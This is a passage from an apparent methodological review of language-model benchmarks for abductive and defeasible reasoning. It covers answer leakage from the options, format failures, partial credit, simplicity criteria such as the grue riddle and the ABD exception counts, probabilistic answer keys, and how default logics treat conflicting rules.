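MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU because GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong ones. The extra options lowered the score expected from random guessing, but more answers could be identified from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a language model are easier to recognise as wrong.

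These figures measure how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone. A low score in this control is only weak evidence that the options contain no useful patterns, since a different model might find one that this model missed.

Program-scored tests can leak in similar ways, because a program has to make the wrong options somehow. Take the lamp theory with the fact "The lamp is plugged in" deleted. A generator might make wrong options by changing one part of the right one:

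- The lamp is plugged in
- The radio is plugged in
- The fan is plugged in
- The lamp is dusty
- The lamp is new

Two wrong options mention the lamp, two others mention being plugged in, and only the right answer mentions both. A model could therefore pick it without seeing any of the rules. If the generator instead drew its wrong options at random from a large theory, the right answer might be the only option about a lamp.

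Length can give the answer away too. If a generator makes wrong exceptions by dropping conditions from the right one, the right one is always the longest. Order can also give it away if the program always lists the reference answer first. Even when the answers are shuffled, a model may tend to pick a particular position, so it helps to show each item in several orders.

The basic control shows only the options, hiding the theory and the observation. Accuracy should then fall to chance. A further control adds the observation but still hides the theory, which would catch a model that simply looks for the option mentioning a lamp. If accuracy in either control is above chance, it can replace 1/m in the correction, though this will overcorrect the score of a model that did not use the shortcut.

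### The same questions with written answers

Models usually score lower when they have to write an answer than when they choose one. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues tested models both ways on the same datasets. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B chose the right explanation in 92.0% of αNLI items and 87.3% of items from e-CARE, a test of everyday causes and effects. When it had to write the explanation, it scored 52.7% on both. Guessing explains only part of the difference, since the scores for choosing would still be 84% and about 75% after correcting for it.

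Weaker reasoning explains only part of the remaining gap. The language model that marked the written answers may have rejected good explanations that differed from the reference. These scores, too, are based on only 50 items per dataset.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on 150 questions about one day's news, with and without five answer options. Accuracy was higher with the options, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. If these are percentage points, blind guessing cannot explain all of GPT-4o-mini's gain, since it adds at most 20 points, even for a model that knows none of the answers. GPT-4o-mini probably also gained from ruling options out. These questions test whether a chatbot can find a fact, so the gap could be different for reasoning.

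Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison because a program can check the written answers. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult problems in both multiple-choice and written-answer form, then compared whether it was marked correct on each problem. Agreement between the two forms was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but failed to produce the right written answer.

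For most subjects, they recommend having a language model check whether a written answer matches a reference, but they note that this works poorly when many different answers are correct. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, for example, it is easier to look for a loop than to compare the drawing with a reference. Tasks that ask for a hypothesis in a rule language usually have many correct answers too, so it is better to use a verifier that computes the hypothesis's consequences.

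### How many rules fit the examples

A model that writes its own rule has little chance of guessing correctly, but the examples may fit more than one rule. Suppose each object has ten yes-or-no attributes, such as red and short, and a rule can have one condition or two joined by "and". Each attribute can be required or ruled out, which gives 20 rules with one condition. There are 45 pairs of attributes and four ways to set each pair, which gives another 180 rules, for a total of 200.

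Now suppose the labels are random, apart from agreeing with the one right rule. Each wrong rule then has a one-in-two chance of giving an example the right label, so the expected number of wrong rules that fit n examples is

199 / 2ⁿ.

With six labels, an average of about three wrong rules still fit, and with ten, about 0.2 do. If a grader accepts only the reference rule, even a perfect solver has to guess among the rules that fit, so it would match the reference in about 31% of tasks with six labels and 91% with ten.

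Random labels make the problem look easier than it is, because many wrong rules resemble the right one. If the right rule is "red and short", the rule "red" gives the same label to three quarters of randomly chosen objects. Of the wrong rules, 34 agree with "red and short" on three quarters of objects, 112 on five eighths, 51 on half and 2 on a quarter. The second row of this table is the sum of their chances of fitting every example. The third row assumes that the test-maker picks equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in SLR-Bench.

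| Expected number of wrong rules that fit | 6 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Labels from "red and short", random objects | 13.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| The same, half of them positive | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

Carefully chosen examples rule out far more alternatives. Suppose a rule must accept an object that is red and short, but reject a copy that differs only in not being red and another that differs only in not being short. The rule must then require both red and short. If rules can have at most two conditions, "red and short" is the only one left after these three examples. SLR-Bench's basic tier uses this kind of copying, which makes its answers both less ambiguous and easier to find.

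The rule language matters as much as the examples. Allowing a third condition raises the number of possible rules from 200 to 1,160. On average, about 1.1 wrong rules then fit ten randomly labelled examples, instead of 0.2. With random labels, each doubling of the number of rules requires one more example to keep that average the same.

If rules can be any length and can use "or", then for every way of labelling the 1,024 kinds of object, there is a rule that fits. Only a complete list of the labelled objects would then determine the answer. A test-maker who wants a unique answer should therefore list all the permitted rules, where that is feasible, and add examples until only one rule fits. Listing the rules is impractical in a test like *ABD*, where the strongest models' valid formulas typically have about a dozen parts.

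### The same theories with and without strict rules

ArgGYM directly tests the effect of permitting more kinds of answer. Deveci and colleagues built 120 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair have the same theory and goal, which is to overturn a justified claim and establish its opposite. In both, the model may add defaults, preferences and the opposite of a disputable premise. Only one version also permits strict rules.

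Strict rules allow shorter solutions. Suppose we want to establish that Tweety doesn't fly, and the theory states as a fact that Tweety has a ring on its leg. The default "ringed birds normally don't fly" would conflict with "birds normally fly", so we would also have to add a preference between them. The strict rule "ringed birds never fly" needs no preference, because an argument can rebut another argument's conclusion only if that conclusion comes from a default.

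For each problem, the generator records the fewest additions in any working solution it finds. This minimum averages 4.0 in the version that forbids strict rules and 2.9 in the version that permits them. The verifier rejects any answer with more than twice the minimum number of additions, so the cap on answer length is also lower, on average, when strict rules are permitted. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each version.

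| Model | Strict rules forbidden | Strict rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort | 76.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 25.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 42.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 20.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with reasoning | 15.8 | 42.5 |

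Permitting strict rules can make a model fail with an answer that would otherwise pass, because it can lower the cap on additions. If the minimum is three additions without strict rules and two with them, the cap falls from six to four. An answer with five additions and no strict rules has the same effect on both theories, but it passes only when strict rules are forbidden. The prompt mentions the cap but, in the published example, doesn't give the number, so the model has to find the shortest solution to know how many additions it may make.

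This cap could account for some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's drop from 86.7% to 60.0%. At low effort, its partial score with strict rules allowed (27.2 out of 100) was lower than its success rate (30.0%). That can happen only if some of its successful answers were longer than the minimum, so other answers may have been too long to pass. The model may also have used strict rules badly, for example by creating a contradiction.

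The cap cannot explain why Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.8% to 44.2%, because a lower cap only makes passing harder. Strict rules must have helped this model find solutions, and their true benefit may be larger than the scores suggest. Qwen3.8-27B's results are harder to explain. Without strict rules, it did better at its highest effort than at low effort, but with them its score fell from 50.8% at low effort to 11.7% at the highest. Using the same cap in both versions would show how much of these differences comes from the strict rules.

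### Partial credit

The cap also creates a sharp boundary in ArgGYM's partial scores. For a problem with a minimum of m additions, a successful answer with n additions earns

0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, m/n).

If the minimum is three additions, a working answer with three earns 1, one with six earns 0.75, and one with seven earns 0. An answer that fails to reach the goal can earn at most 0.25. One that leaves both the claim and its opposite undecided would earn 0.1.

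For lists of answers, a common partial score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the submitted answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model submitted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose one of four options is right and the model selects all four. Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so it gets an F1 of 0.4 without choosing between them, whereas an all-or-nothing score would give it 0. Partial scores therefore need a baseline too, such as the score for selecting everything or for always giving the same label. In *AbductionBench*, the average score on the version of αNLI that lets models select more than one explanation was 75.0% by exact match and 82.8% by F1.

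Partial credit can be more useful in training, because a model that never succeeds learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. When Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, only 1 of 2,480 sampled answers to the weakest-link preference problems earned a reward, which helps explain why training had no effect there. The model did not need partial credit on the other tasks that involve changing a theory, because it already solved some of them. Its success rate across all six theory-changing tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%.

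The six analysis tasks improved less, from 16.4% to 26.6%. Most of that gain came from three of the four tasks that gave partial credit during training. The task of writing out the argument for a claim gave no partial credit and did not improve. This fits the idea that partial credit helps, but the tasks differ in other ways, and the experiment had no run without partial credit.

### Answers the program cannot read

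A format failure is an answer that the program cannot read or that breaks the output rules. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the program cannot read the other 20. Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives 60%, while leaving them out gives 60/80, or 75%. If every unreadable answer contained a correct inference, the true figure would be 80%. Readers can work out all three percentages if a report gives the numbers of right, wrong and unreadable answers.

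*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests how well models judge the risk of bias in medical studies, leaves unreadable answers out of the score. GPT-5.1 had 626 readable answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 554. If both models faced the same questions, a score of 80% on Gemini's readable answers would fall to at most 71% if unreadable answers counted as wrong.

Leaving these answers out can also make the remaining questions easier on average. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple pattern-matching program failed to find the chosen option in 5.2% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's responses to ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and in 47.4% of its responses to the harder MMLU-Pro. For the smallest EuroLLM model, the program failed on 98.7% of ARC Easy responses, so a score based on the remaining 1.3% would be almost meaningless.

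Cut-off answers need a separate count, because a model that runs out of space may have been reasoning correctly. *PetriBench* (2026) counts them apart from other unreadable answers, and Cooper and colleagues count unreadable, cut-off and wrong answers separately in DeFAb. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) separates format errors from responses that filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), format failures generally affected about a tenth of samples, but in one setting the rate for Gemma 3 12B rose to 100% because its context window was full.

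Forcing a model to output a valid option would prevent many of these failures, but *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that it would also change what the test measures. The paper instead reports both accuracy and the share of responses with exactly one valid option.

When the answer is a rule, format errors are harder to separate from reasoning errors. Across ArgGYM's analysis tasks, only 6.7% of failed answers contained unreadable lines, but most of these came from the task of translating a description into formal rules, where they made up 31% of failures. Some may be typing errors rather than misreadings of the description, while others may come from an inability to express the description as a rule, which is part of what the task tests.

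Separately counting the answers that hit the length limit can also change how we interpret an improvement. After training on ArgGYM, Qwen3.5-4B gained 5.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the share of its answers that hit the limit fell from 6.6% to 1.5%. On the questions where neither version hit the limit, the gain was only 1.9 points, which is small enough to be chance.

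## Choosing among hypotheses that all fit: simplicity, exception counts and held-out cases

Several hypotheses may pass all of a verifier's checks. Since they fit the observations equally well, the test-maker has to add a preference to choose one.

### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the rule that all emeralds are green. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a rival rule, that all emeralds are *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit both rules. But the first rule predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while Goodman's predicts that they will be blue.

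The date in the definition of "grue" does not settle whether the word is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words are basic. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, meaning blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment describes how we choose our words but does not guarantee that the choice is right.

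Preferring the simpler rule does not avoid the problem, because what counts as simple depends on our language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) attributes this reply to Goodman. Formula length in program-scored tests also depends on the language. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures length in nodes, the parts of a formula. The related test *ABD* counts each operator, property and variable as one node, so P(x) has two.

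Suppose a designer describes objects by two properties, P and Q, and then replaces Q with Q′, which an object has if it has exactly one of P and Q. The new description contains the same information, since an object has Q if it has exactly one of P and Q′. But the two-node formula Q(x) now becomes

(P(x) and not Q′(x)) or (not P(x) and Q′(x)),

which has 13 nodes. The designer has made a simple rule look complicated just by choosing different basic properties.

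Philosophers are still proposing solutions to Goodman's riddle. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a solution must not only deal with "grue" but also explain why scientists take some models seriously and not others that the data support equally well.

### Five standards that can disagree

Test-makers use at least five standards to choose among hypotheses that fit: the fewest assumptions, the shortest formula, the fewest exceptions, success on held-out cases, and the highest probability given the evidence. These standards can lead to different answers even in a tiny example, such as one with five birds and the default that birds fly unless they are abnormal.

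| Bird | Heavy | Swims | Long neck | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ostrich | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Swan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duck | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sparrow | No | No | No | Yes |

The task is to say which birds are abnormal without mentioning flight. An abnormal bird may still fly, so all three answers below fit.

| Answer | Assumptions | Nodes, as one formula | Birds marked abnormal |
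|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy birds are abnormal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heavy birds are abnormal unless they swim and have long necks | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| The penguin is abnormal; the ostrich is abnormal | 2 | 7 | 2 |

"Heavy birds" is the shortest answer, but it makes an unnecessary exception of the swan. The long-neck rule avoids that but is seven nodes longer. The list of names is no use for other birds. Held-out cases could favour either of the first two answers. If a new group includes a swan with a broken wing, "heavy birds" still works and the long-neck rule fails. If all the new swans are healthy, both work, and the long-neck rule again makes fewer exceptions.

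To compare the rules' probabilities, we need to know how often abnormal birds fly. Suppose they fly half the time, while normal birds always fly. The pattern in the table then has a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8 under "heavy birds" and (1/2)² = 1/4 under the longer rule. If the two rules had equal prior probabilities (their probabilities before the evidence), the longer one is now twice as probable. If we instead halve a rule's prior probability for each extra node, the shorter rule starts out 128 times as probable as the longer one and is still 64 times as probable after the evidence.

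The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* similarly separates elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of things it postulates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates a related conflict with chimpanzees that reach for food where an experimenter cannot see them. Supporters of two competing accounts can each call theirs simpler. One account explains many such experiments with a single hypothesis, that chimpanzees understand what others see. The other does not assume this ability, but needs a different explanation, based on learned responses to behaviour, for each experiment.

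There are also two different reasons to prefer simplicity. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line is also a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero, so "the points lie on a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the points lie on some such curve". The statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave the second reason in 1973, which is that a complicated model can fit existing data perfectly and still predict new data badly. Test-makers can check this second reason by comparing how well short and long rules predict new cases.

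### Rewarding assumptions that explain more

Sun and Saparov prefer the fewest assumptions. The name of their test, with its hidden statements about wumpuses and other invented creatures, is INABHYD. Besides strong and weak accuracy, it has a quality score based on how much each proposed statement explains. Let H be the model's set of hypotheses, H\* the set of hidden statements, and n(h) the number of times that the proofs of the observations use h. If H explains every observation, its quality is

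q(H) = (average n(h) for h in H) / (average n(h) for h in H\*).

If any observation remains unexplained, the quality is 0.

In the worked example, the three hidden statements are "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals". The proofs use each one three times, so the average is 3. A model finds the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds "all cats are hairy". The proofs use its five statements 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3.

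A model that simply repeats the observations gets perfect weak accuracy but a quality score of only about 1/3, because each repeated statement explains one observation, while a hidden statement explains about three.

The quality score does not penalize rules that are too broad. In one published problem, Nicole, Sharon and Raymond are all "gergits", every gergit is a "dalpist", and all three are moderate. The hidden statement is that every gergit is moderate. "All dalpists are moderate" explains the same three observations, so it gets the same quality score, although strong accuracy counts it as wrong. Sun and Saparov describe the hidden statements as the unique answer with the fewest new assumptions, but in this problem both rules require only one.

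There is still a reason to prefer the narrower rule. All eight people in the problem are dalpists, and three of them are gergits. If all eight were moderate and someone reported on three at random, the chance of picking exactly the three gergits would be 1 in 56. A probability calculation could take this coincidence into account, but counting assumptions does not.

Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on 100 problems per setting. When a problem had one missing statement and one level of classes, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as the number of levels rose. At four levels, Gemma 3 27B explained the observations in nearly 50% of problems where it had to place an individual in a class, but in only about 10% where it had to place one class inside another.

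Problems with several missing statements were much harder. Every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% on one-level problems to below 50% on two-level problems, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Four-level problems have about 47 given statements, 20 observations and six or seven missing statements. The models still explained all the observations in at least 20% of these problems, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

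Low average quality can also reflect incomplete explanations, because an answer that misses even one observation gets a quality of 0, however simple it is. A model that explains every observation in 20% of problems can average only about 0.2, even if those answers match the hidden statements exactly. Averaging quality over only the successful answers would separate missed observations from needless complexity.

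Sun and Saparov's remedies helped only partly. Showing a model eight solved problems improved strong accuracy and quality at three and four levels if the solved problems had as many levels as the new one. Solved problems with a single level made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but they also explained the observations more often than they found the hidden statements. Fine-tuning the small Qwen3-4B model on similar problems raised its strong accuracy by 11.0% at one level and only 1.5% at four.

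Three annotators also chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 problems, and the quality score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time. Always choosing the shortest explanation would have matched it 51% of the time. But the annotators had been told to choose an explanation that was "as concise as possible", so the result shows that the score measures roughly what its designers intended, not that people prefer such explanations without being told to.

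### Counting exceptions in ABD

In *ABD*, the preferred hypothesis is the one with the fewest exceptions. A model receives a default rule and several small worlds, and writes one formula, α(x), that defines "abnormal" in all of them. Each world has 9 to 12 objects, two properties (P and Q) and two relations (R and S). In one of the seven defaults, anything related by R to an object with property P normally has property Q. For instance, if anyone who sits next to a person with a cold normally sneezes, the formula has to define who is exempt.

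Each task also restricts the symbols that α may use. The published example excludes those in the default's conclusion. Otherwise, the model could define an abnormal object as one that meets the default's condition but not its conclusion. That definition would always work, with the fewest possible exceptions, but it wouldn't explain why any object is an exception.

A formula is *valid* if the default holds in every world once α replaces "abnormal". Its cost is the number of objects it marks, and the gap compares this with the smallest number that would do:

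Cost(α) = sum over worlds of the number of objects that α marks
OptCost = sum over worlds of the fewest objects that could be marked
Gap(α) = Cost(α) − OptCost

In the world of five birds, "heavy birds are abnormal" marks three birds where two suffice, so its gap is 3 − 2 = 1. The longer rule about necks has a gap of 0. If the permitted symbols did not include "long neck", no formula could mark the penguin or the swan without the other, because both are heavy and both swim. A gap of 1 would then be the best possible. The solver ignores this limit when it computes the minimum, because it can pick the exceptions in each world one by one. A positive gap therefore does not prove that a better formula exists.

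The 600 tasks treat unknown facts in three ways:

- *Full observation* (195 tasks): there are no unknown facts.
- *Partial observation* (243 tasks): a formula is valid if it works for at least one way of filling in the unknown facts. Its cost comes from the most favourable way that works.
- *Skeptical* (162 tasks): a formula must work for every way of filling them in, and its cost comes from the least favourable.

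If the swan's weight is unknown, the rule "Heavy birds are abnormal" has two exceptions under partial observation, since the swan may be light, and three under the skeptical treatment. If the penguin's weight is unknown instead, the rule is valid under partial observation but not under the skeptical treatment, because a light penguin would violate the default.

### Results on new worlds

Batzoglou tested eleven models on ABD, then tried each formula on five held-out worlds per task. The table covers all 600 tasks. The gap is the average number of unnecessary exceptions per world. Both the gap and the formula length are calculated only from formulas that were valid on the given worlds.

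| Model | Valid on given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Gap on given worlds | Formula length (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 1.21 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9% | 49.6% | 1.23 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 1.25 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
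| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 11.1 |
| Hermes 4 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.80 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 has the best exception count by a clear margin, but its formulas are by far the longest and most of them fail on new worlds. Opus 4.6's validity also falls, from 98.8% on the given worlds to 62.2% on new ones. Most of that fall comes from the tasks with unknown facts. Its validity drops from 98% to 51% under partial observation and from 99% to 49% under the skeptical treatment, but only from 100% to 87% under full observation.

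The test on new worlds is strict because a formula fails if it is invalid on any one of the five. Of GPT-5.4's formulas that were valid on the given worlds, 28.5% were valid on all five new ones. If every formula had the same chance of being valid on each new world, independently of the others, that chance would be about 78%, since 0.78⁵ is about 0.29.

Batzoglou attributes the failures to *case-splitting*, in which a formula describes accidental features of each world instead of a common pattern. The table suggests another cause as well, because the models with more unnecessary exceptions kept more of their validity on new worlds. The ratio of a model's validity on new worlds to its validity on the given ones is 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.63 for Opus 4.6, 0.86 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.91 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.96 for GPT-4o. The order is almost the same in the rest of the table.

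Part of this pattern follows from the definition of validity. When there are no unknown facts, a formula is valid if it marks every object that breaks the default, whatever else it marks. Unnecessary exceptions therefore make a formula more likely to stay valid in new worlds, and a formula that marks everything as abnormal would be valid in all of them. A fall in validity can mean that a formula described accidental features of the original worlds, or only that it marked no unnecessary exceptions. High validity on new worlds is impressive only when the gap is also small. Gaps were larger on the new worlds, where formulas that stayed valid typically made about one more unnecessary exception per world than before.

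Each task also has a built-in formula, which the generator takes from a library of templates. Batzoglou calls this formula an anchor rather than the only correct answer. The generator makes random worlds and keeps those in which the formula is valid and marks at most one object more than necessary. The formula does not produce the exceptions, and another formula may mark fewer objects. GPT-5.4 beat the built-in formula in 56.8% of its valid answers under full and partial observation, with formulas that averaged 90 nodes.

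The generator applies the same checks to held-out worlds, so it discards any world where the built-in formula fails. This favors answers that resemble that formula. Some bad rules would also pass all of ABD's held-out tests, such as a rule equivalent to "grue" that worked in worlds of up to 12 objects but failed in larger ones.

All these results come from model versions available between January and March 2026. *Hypothesis Frontier*, from August 2026, includes several newer systems, but it uses labelled examples and does not repeat ABD.

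### Whether shorter rules really predict better

ABD cannot separate the effect of long formulas from the effect of having no spare exceptions. Batzoglou's INDUCTION benchmark can, because it labels every object as in or out of an unknown class, so marking an extra object is an error. A built-in formula generates the labels in both the given and the held-out worlds, so that formula is the true rule by construction.

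In the 375 INDUCTION tasks with no unknown facts, formulas close in length to the built-in one did much better on new worlds than longer ones. When GPT-5.4's formula fitted the given worlds and was at most one node longer than the built-in one, it labelled every object correctly in 92.6% of new worlds. Its longer formulas did so in 24.8%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 88.7% and 15.9%.

Batzoglou also compared compact and very long formulas that different models had written for the same task, because harder tasks might produce both longer formulas and more failures. The comparison left out formulas identical to the built-in one, which are certain to succeed. The compact formulas were right in 86.9% of new worlds and the long ones in 12.5%. This is good evidence for Akaike's reason for preferring simplicity, at least where the true rule is short. Every built-in formula in INDUCTION comes from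 a library of fairly small templates.

Short formulas can still fail on new worlds when the evidence is weak. In another part of INDUCTION, a formula must label some worlds exactly and make at least one mistake in each of the others. Many wrong formulas meet these conditions. GPT-5.4's formulas close to the built-in length were right in 12.1% of new worlds, compared with 1.9% for its longer ones.

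Shortening a formula after a model has written it does not help much either. *Hypothesis Frontier* uses a program to simplify formulas that fit, as long as their labels for the given worlds do not change. The program made many formulas much shorter, but most behaved the same on new worlds as before. Length therefore seems to be mainly a sign of how a model produced its formula. A model that describes the worlds case by case usually writes a long formula, and shortening that formula does not turn it into a general rule.

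### Keeping several hypotheses, with probabilities

A test can also avoid choosing a single best hypothesis, as GEAR does. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses problems small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits, such as all the networks of cause and effect consistent with a set of experiments. It scores a model on how many different valid hypotheses the model produces. Models often gave valid answers, but as the number of possible hypotheses grew, they kept repeating a few of them. Like GEAR's measures, this score does not depend on how plausible a hypothesis is.

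Probabilities make it possible to keep all the hypotheses and still rank them. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this approach to produce answers for training. Their questions ask, for example, how strong an athlete is, given the results of a few matches. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario and questions about it.
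2. A language model turns the scenario into a *probabilistic program*, which states how likely each level of strength is beforehand and how strength affects the results.
3. Software runs the program and calculates the posterior distribution, meaning how probable each answer is given the observations.

The answer key is the whole distribution. If pₖ is the probability that the program assigns to answer k on a scale from 0 to 100, and p̂ₖ is the model's probability, training reduces

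loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ,

which is lowest when the two distributions are the same. A model that is certain of the most probable answer therefore does worse than one that is uncertain to the right degree.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on such questions. Training brought the models closer to the programs' answers on new kinds of match history, and training on sport alone also helped with questions about healthcare. On sports questions that people had also answered, the R² between Llama's estimates and the human ones (a measure of agreement, at most 1) rose from 0.509 to 0.775. The R² for probabilistic programs from an earlier project was 0.769.

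The main objection is that the designer, or in this case a language model, chooses the prior. In the bird example, changing the prior changed which hypothesis won. Similarly, a single win is mostly luck under a prior where most athletes are about equally strong, but evidence of strength under a prior where they differ widely. Two programs with these priors can both calculate perfectly and still give different answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their answers are only as good as the programs' descriptions of the scenarios.

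This makes one of Zhang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. The answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were further from the programs' answers than those from the untrained Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. Zhang and colleagues count this as poor performance by Gemini, but Gemini may have made different assumptions about sport. The agreement with human estimates suggests the programs' assumptions are reasonable for sport, but there was no such comparison for healthcare.

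Tests with known answers avoid this difficulty, and the trained models improved on those as well. On MMLU, the average mismatch between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112. That does not show that the priors were right, because training on spread-out distributions could reduce overconfidence whatever the priors were. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence lowered the mismatch to 0.100, but rescaling the trained model's confidence lowered it to 0.069, so training reduced the mismatch beyond what rescaling alone achieved.

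The prior in a probabilistic program is explicit, so another researcher can change it, rerun the program and see which answers depend on it. When a test favors the shortest formula, the choice of basic properties builds in a similar assumption that is much easier to miss.

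## What the symbolic answer is true of: the chosen logic, the program, the wording and the world

Before a program can work out what follows from a theory, someone has to choose a logic, write software that applies it and match the formulas to English sentences. A mistake or a debatable choice at any of these steps can make the computed answer wrong. Even if all three steps go well, the theory may be false.

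### When defaults conflict

In the Nixon diamond, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. A *sceptical* logic draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. A *credulous* logic allows either conclusion, but not both together. According to *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012), Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) is credulous, while defeasible logics are sceptical. A test based on a credulous logic would have to accept either "yes" or "no" as correct, while a test based on a sceptical logic would accept only "unknown".

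Sceptical logics also disagree with one another. Some work out every consistent way of settling a conflict between rules and keep only the conclusions they share. In *Reasoning on DL-Lite_R with Defeasibility in ASP* (2021), Nixon is a pacifist in one model and not in another, and a conclusion follows only if it holds in both. Suppose also that pacifists are normally politically active, and so are people who reject pacifism. This approach would then conclude that Nixon is politically active. Nute's defeasible logic would not, because it first has to prove either that Nixon is a pacifist or that he is not, and it can prove neither.

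Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, discuss a longer version of the diamond, in which Nixon is also a football fan:

```
quaker        ⇒  pacifist
republican    ⇒  not-pacifist
pacifist      ⇒  antimilitary
football-fan  ⇒  not-antimilitary
```

Under an *ambiguity-blocking* logic, the conclusion is that Nixon is not antimilitary. The last default supports this, and the only rule against it requires Nixon to be a pacifist. The solver cannot prove that he is, so it ignores that rule.

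An *ambiguity-propagating* logic draws no conclusion about Nixon's view of the military, because the doubt about his pacifism carries over to it. Such a logic disregards an opposing rule only if nothing supports the rule's condition, and being a Quaker supports being a pacifist.

There are three consistent ways to settle both conflicts: Nixon is a pacifist and antimilitary, a pacifist but not antimilitary, or neither. The ambiguity-blocking answer, that he is not antimilitary, holds in only two of the three, which is a reason to withhold judgement.

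Current tests differ in this respect. Cooper and colleagues use an ambiguity-blocking logic in DeFAb. Sadhu and colleagues adapted DeReLab's program from a theory of inheritance that Antoniou and colleagues treat as a special case of such a logic. Under ArgGYM's grounded semantics, the arguments for and against Nixon being a pacifist defeat each other, as do the arguments about his view of the military. Every claim therefore stays undecided, and "not antimilitary", which would be the right answer in DeFAb's logic, would be wrong.

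*Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) describes ambiguity propagation as "a more extreme form of skepticism", and the right amount of skepticism may depend on what is at stake. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) gives a legal example in which the court cannot determine whether a defendant was responsible. Under an ambiguity-blocking logic, it follows that the defendant is not guilty, and a further rule then awards the defendant compensation. Acquittal seems right, but compensation seems too generous when the evidence is balanced. The paper proposes awarding compensation only if the not-guilty conclusion also follows under ambiguity propagation, so this single case needs both logics.

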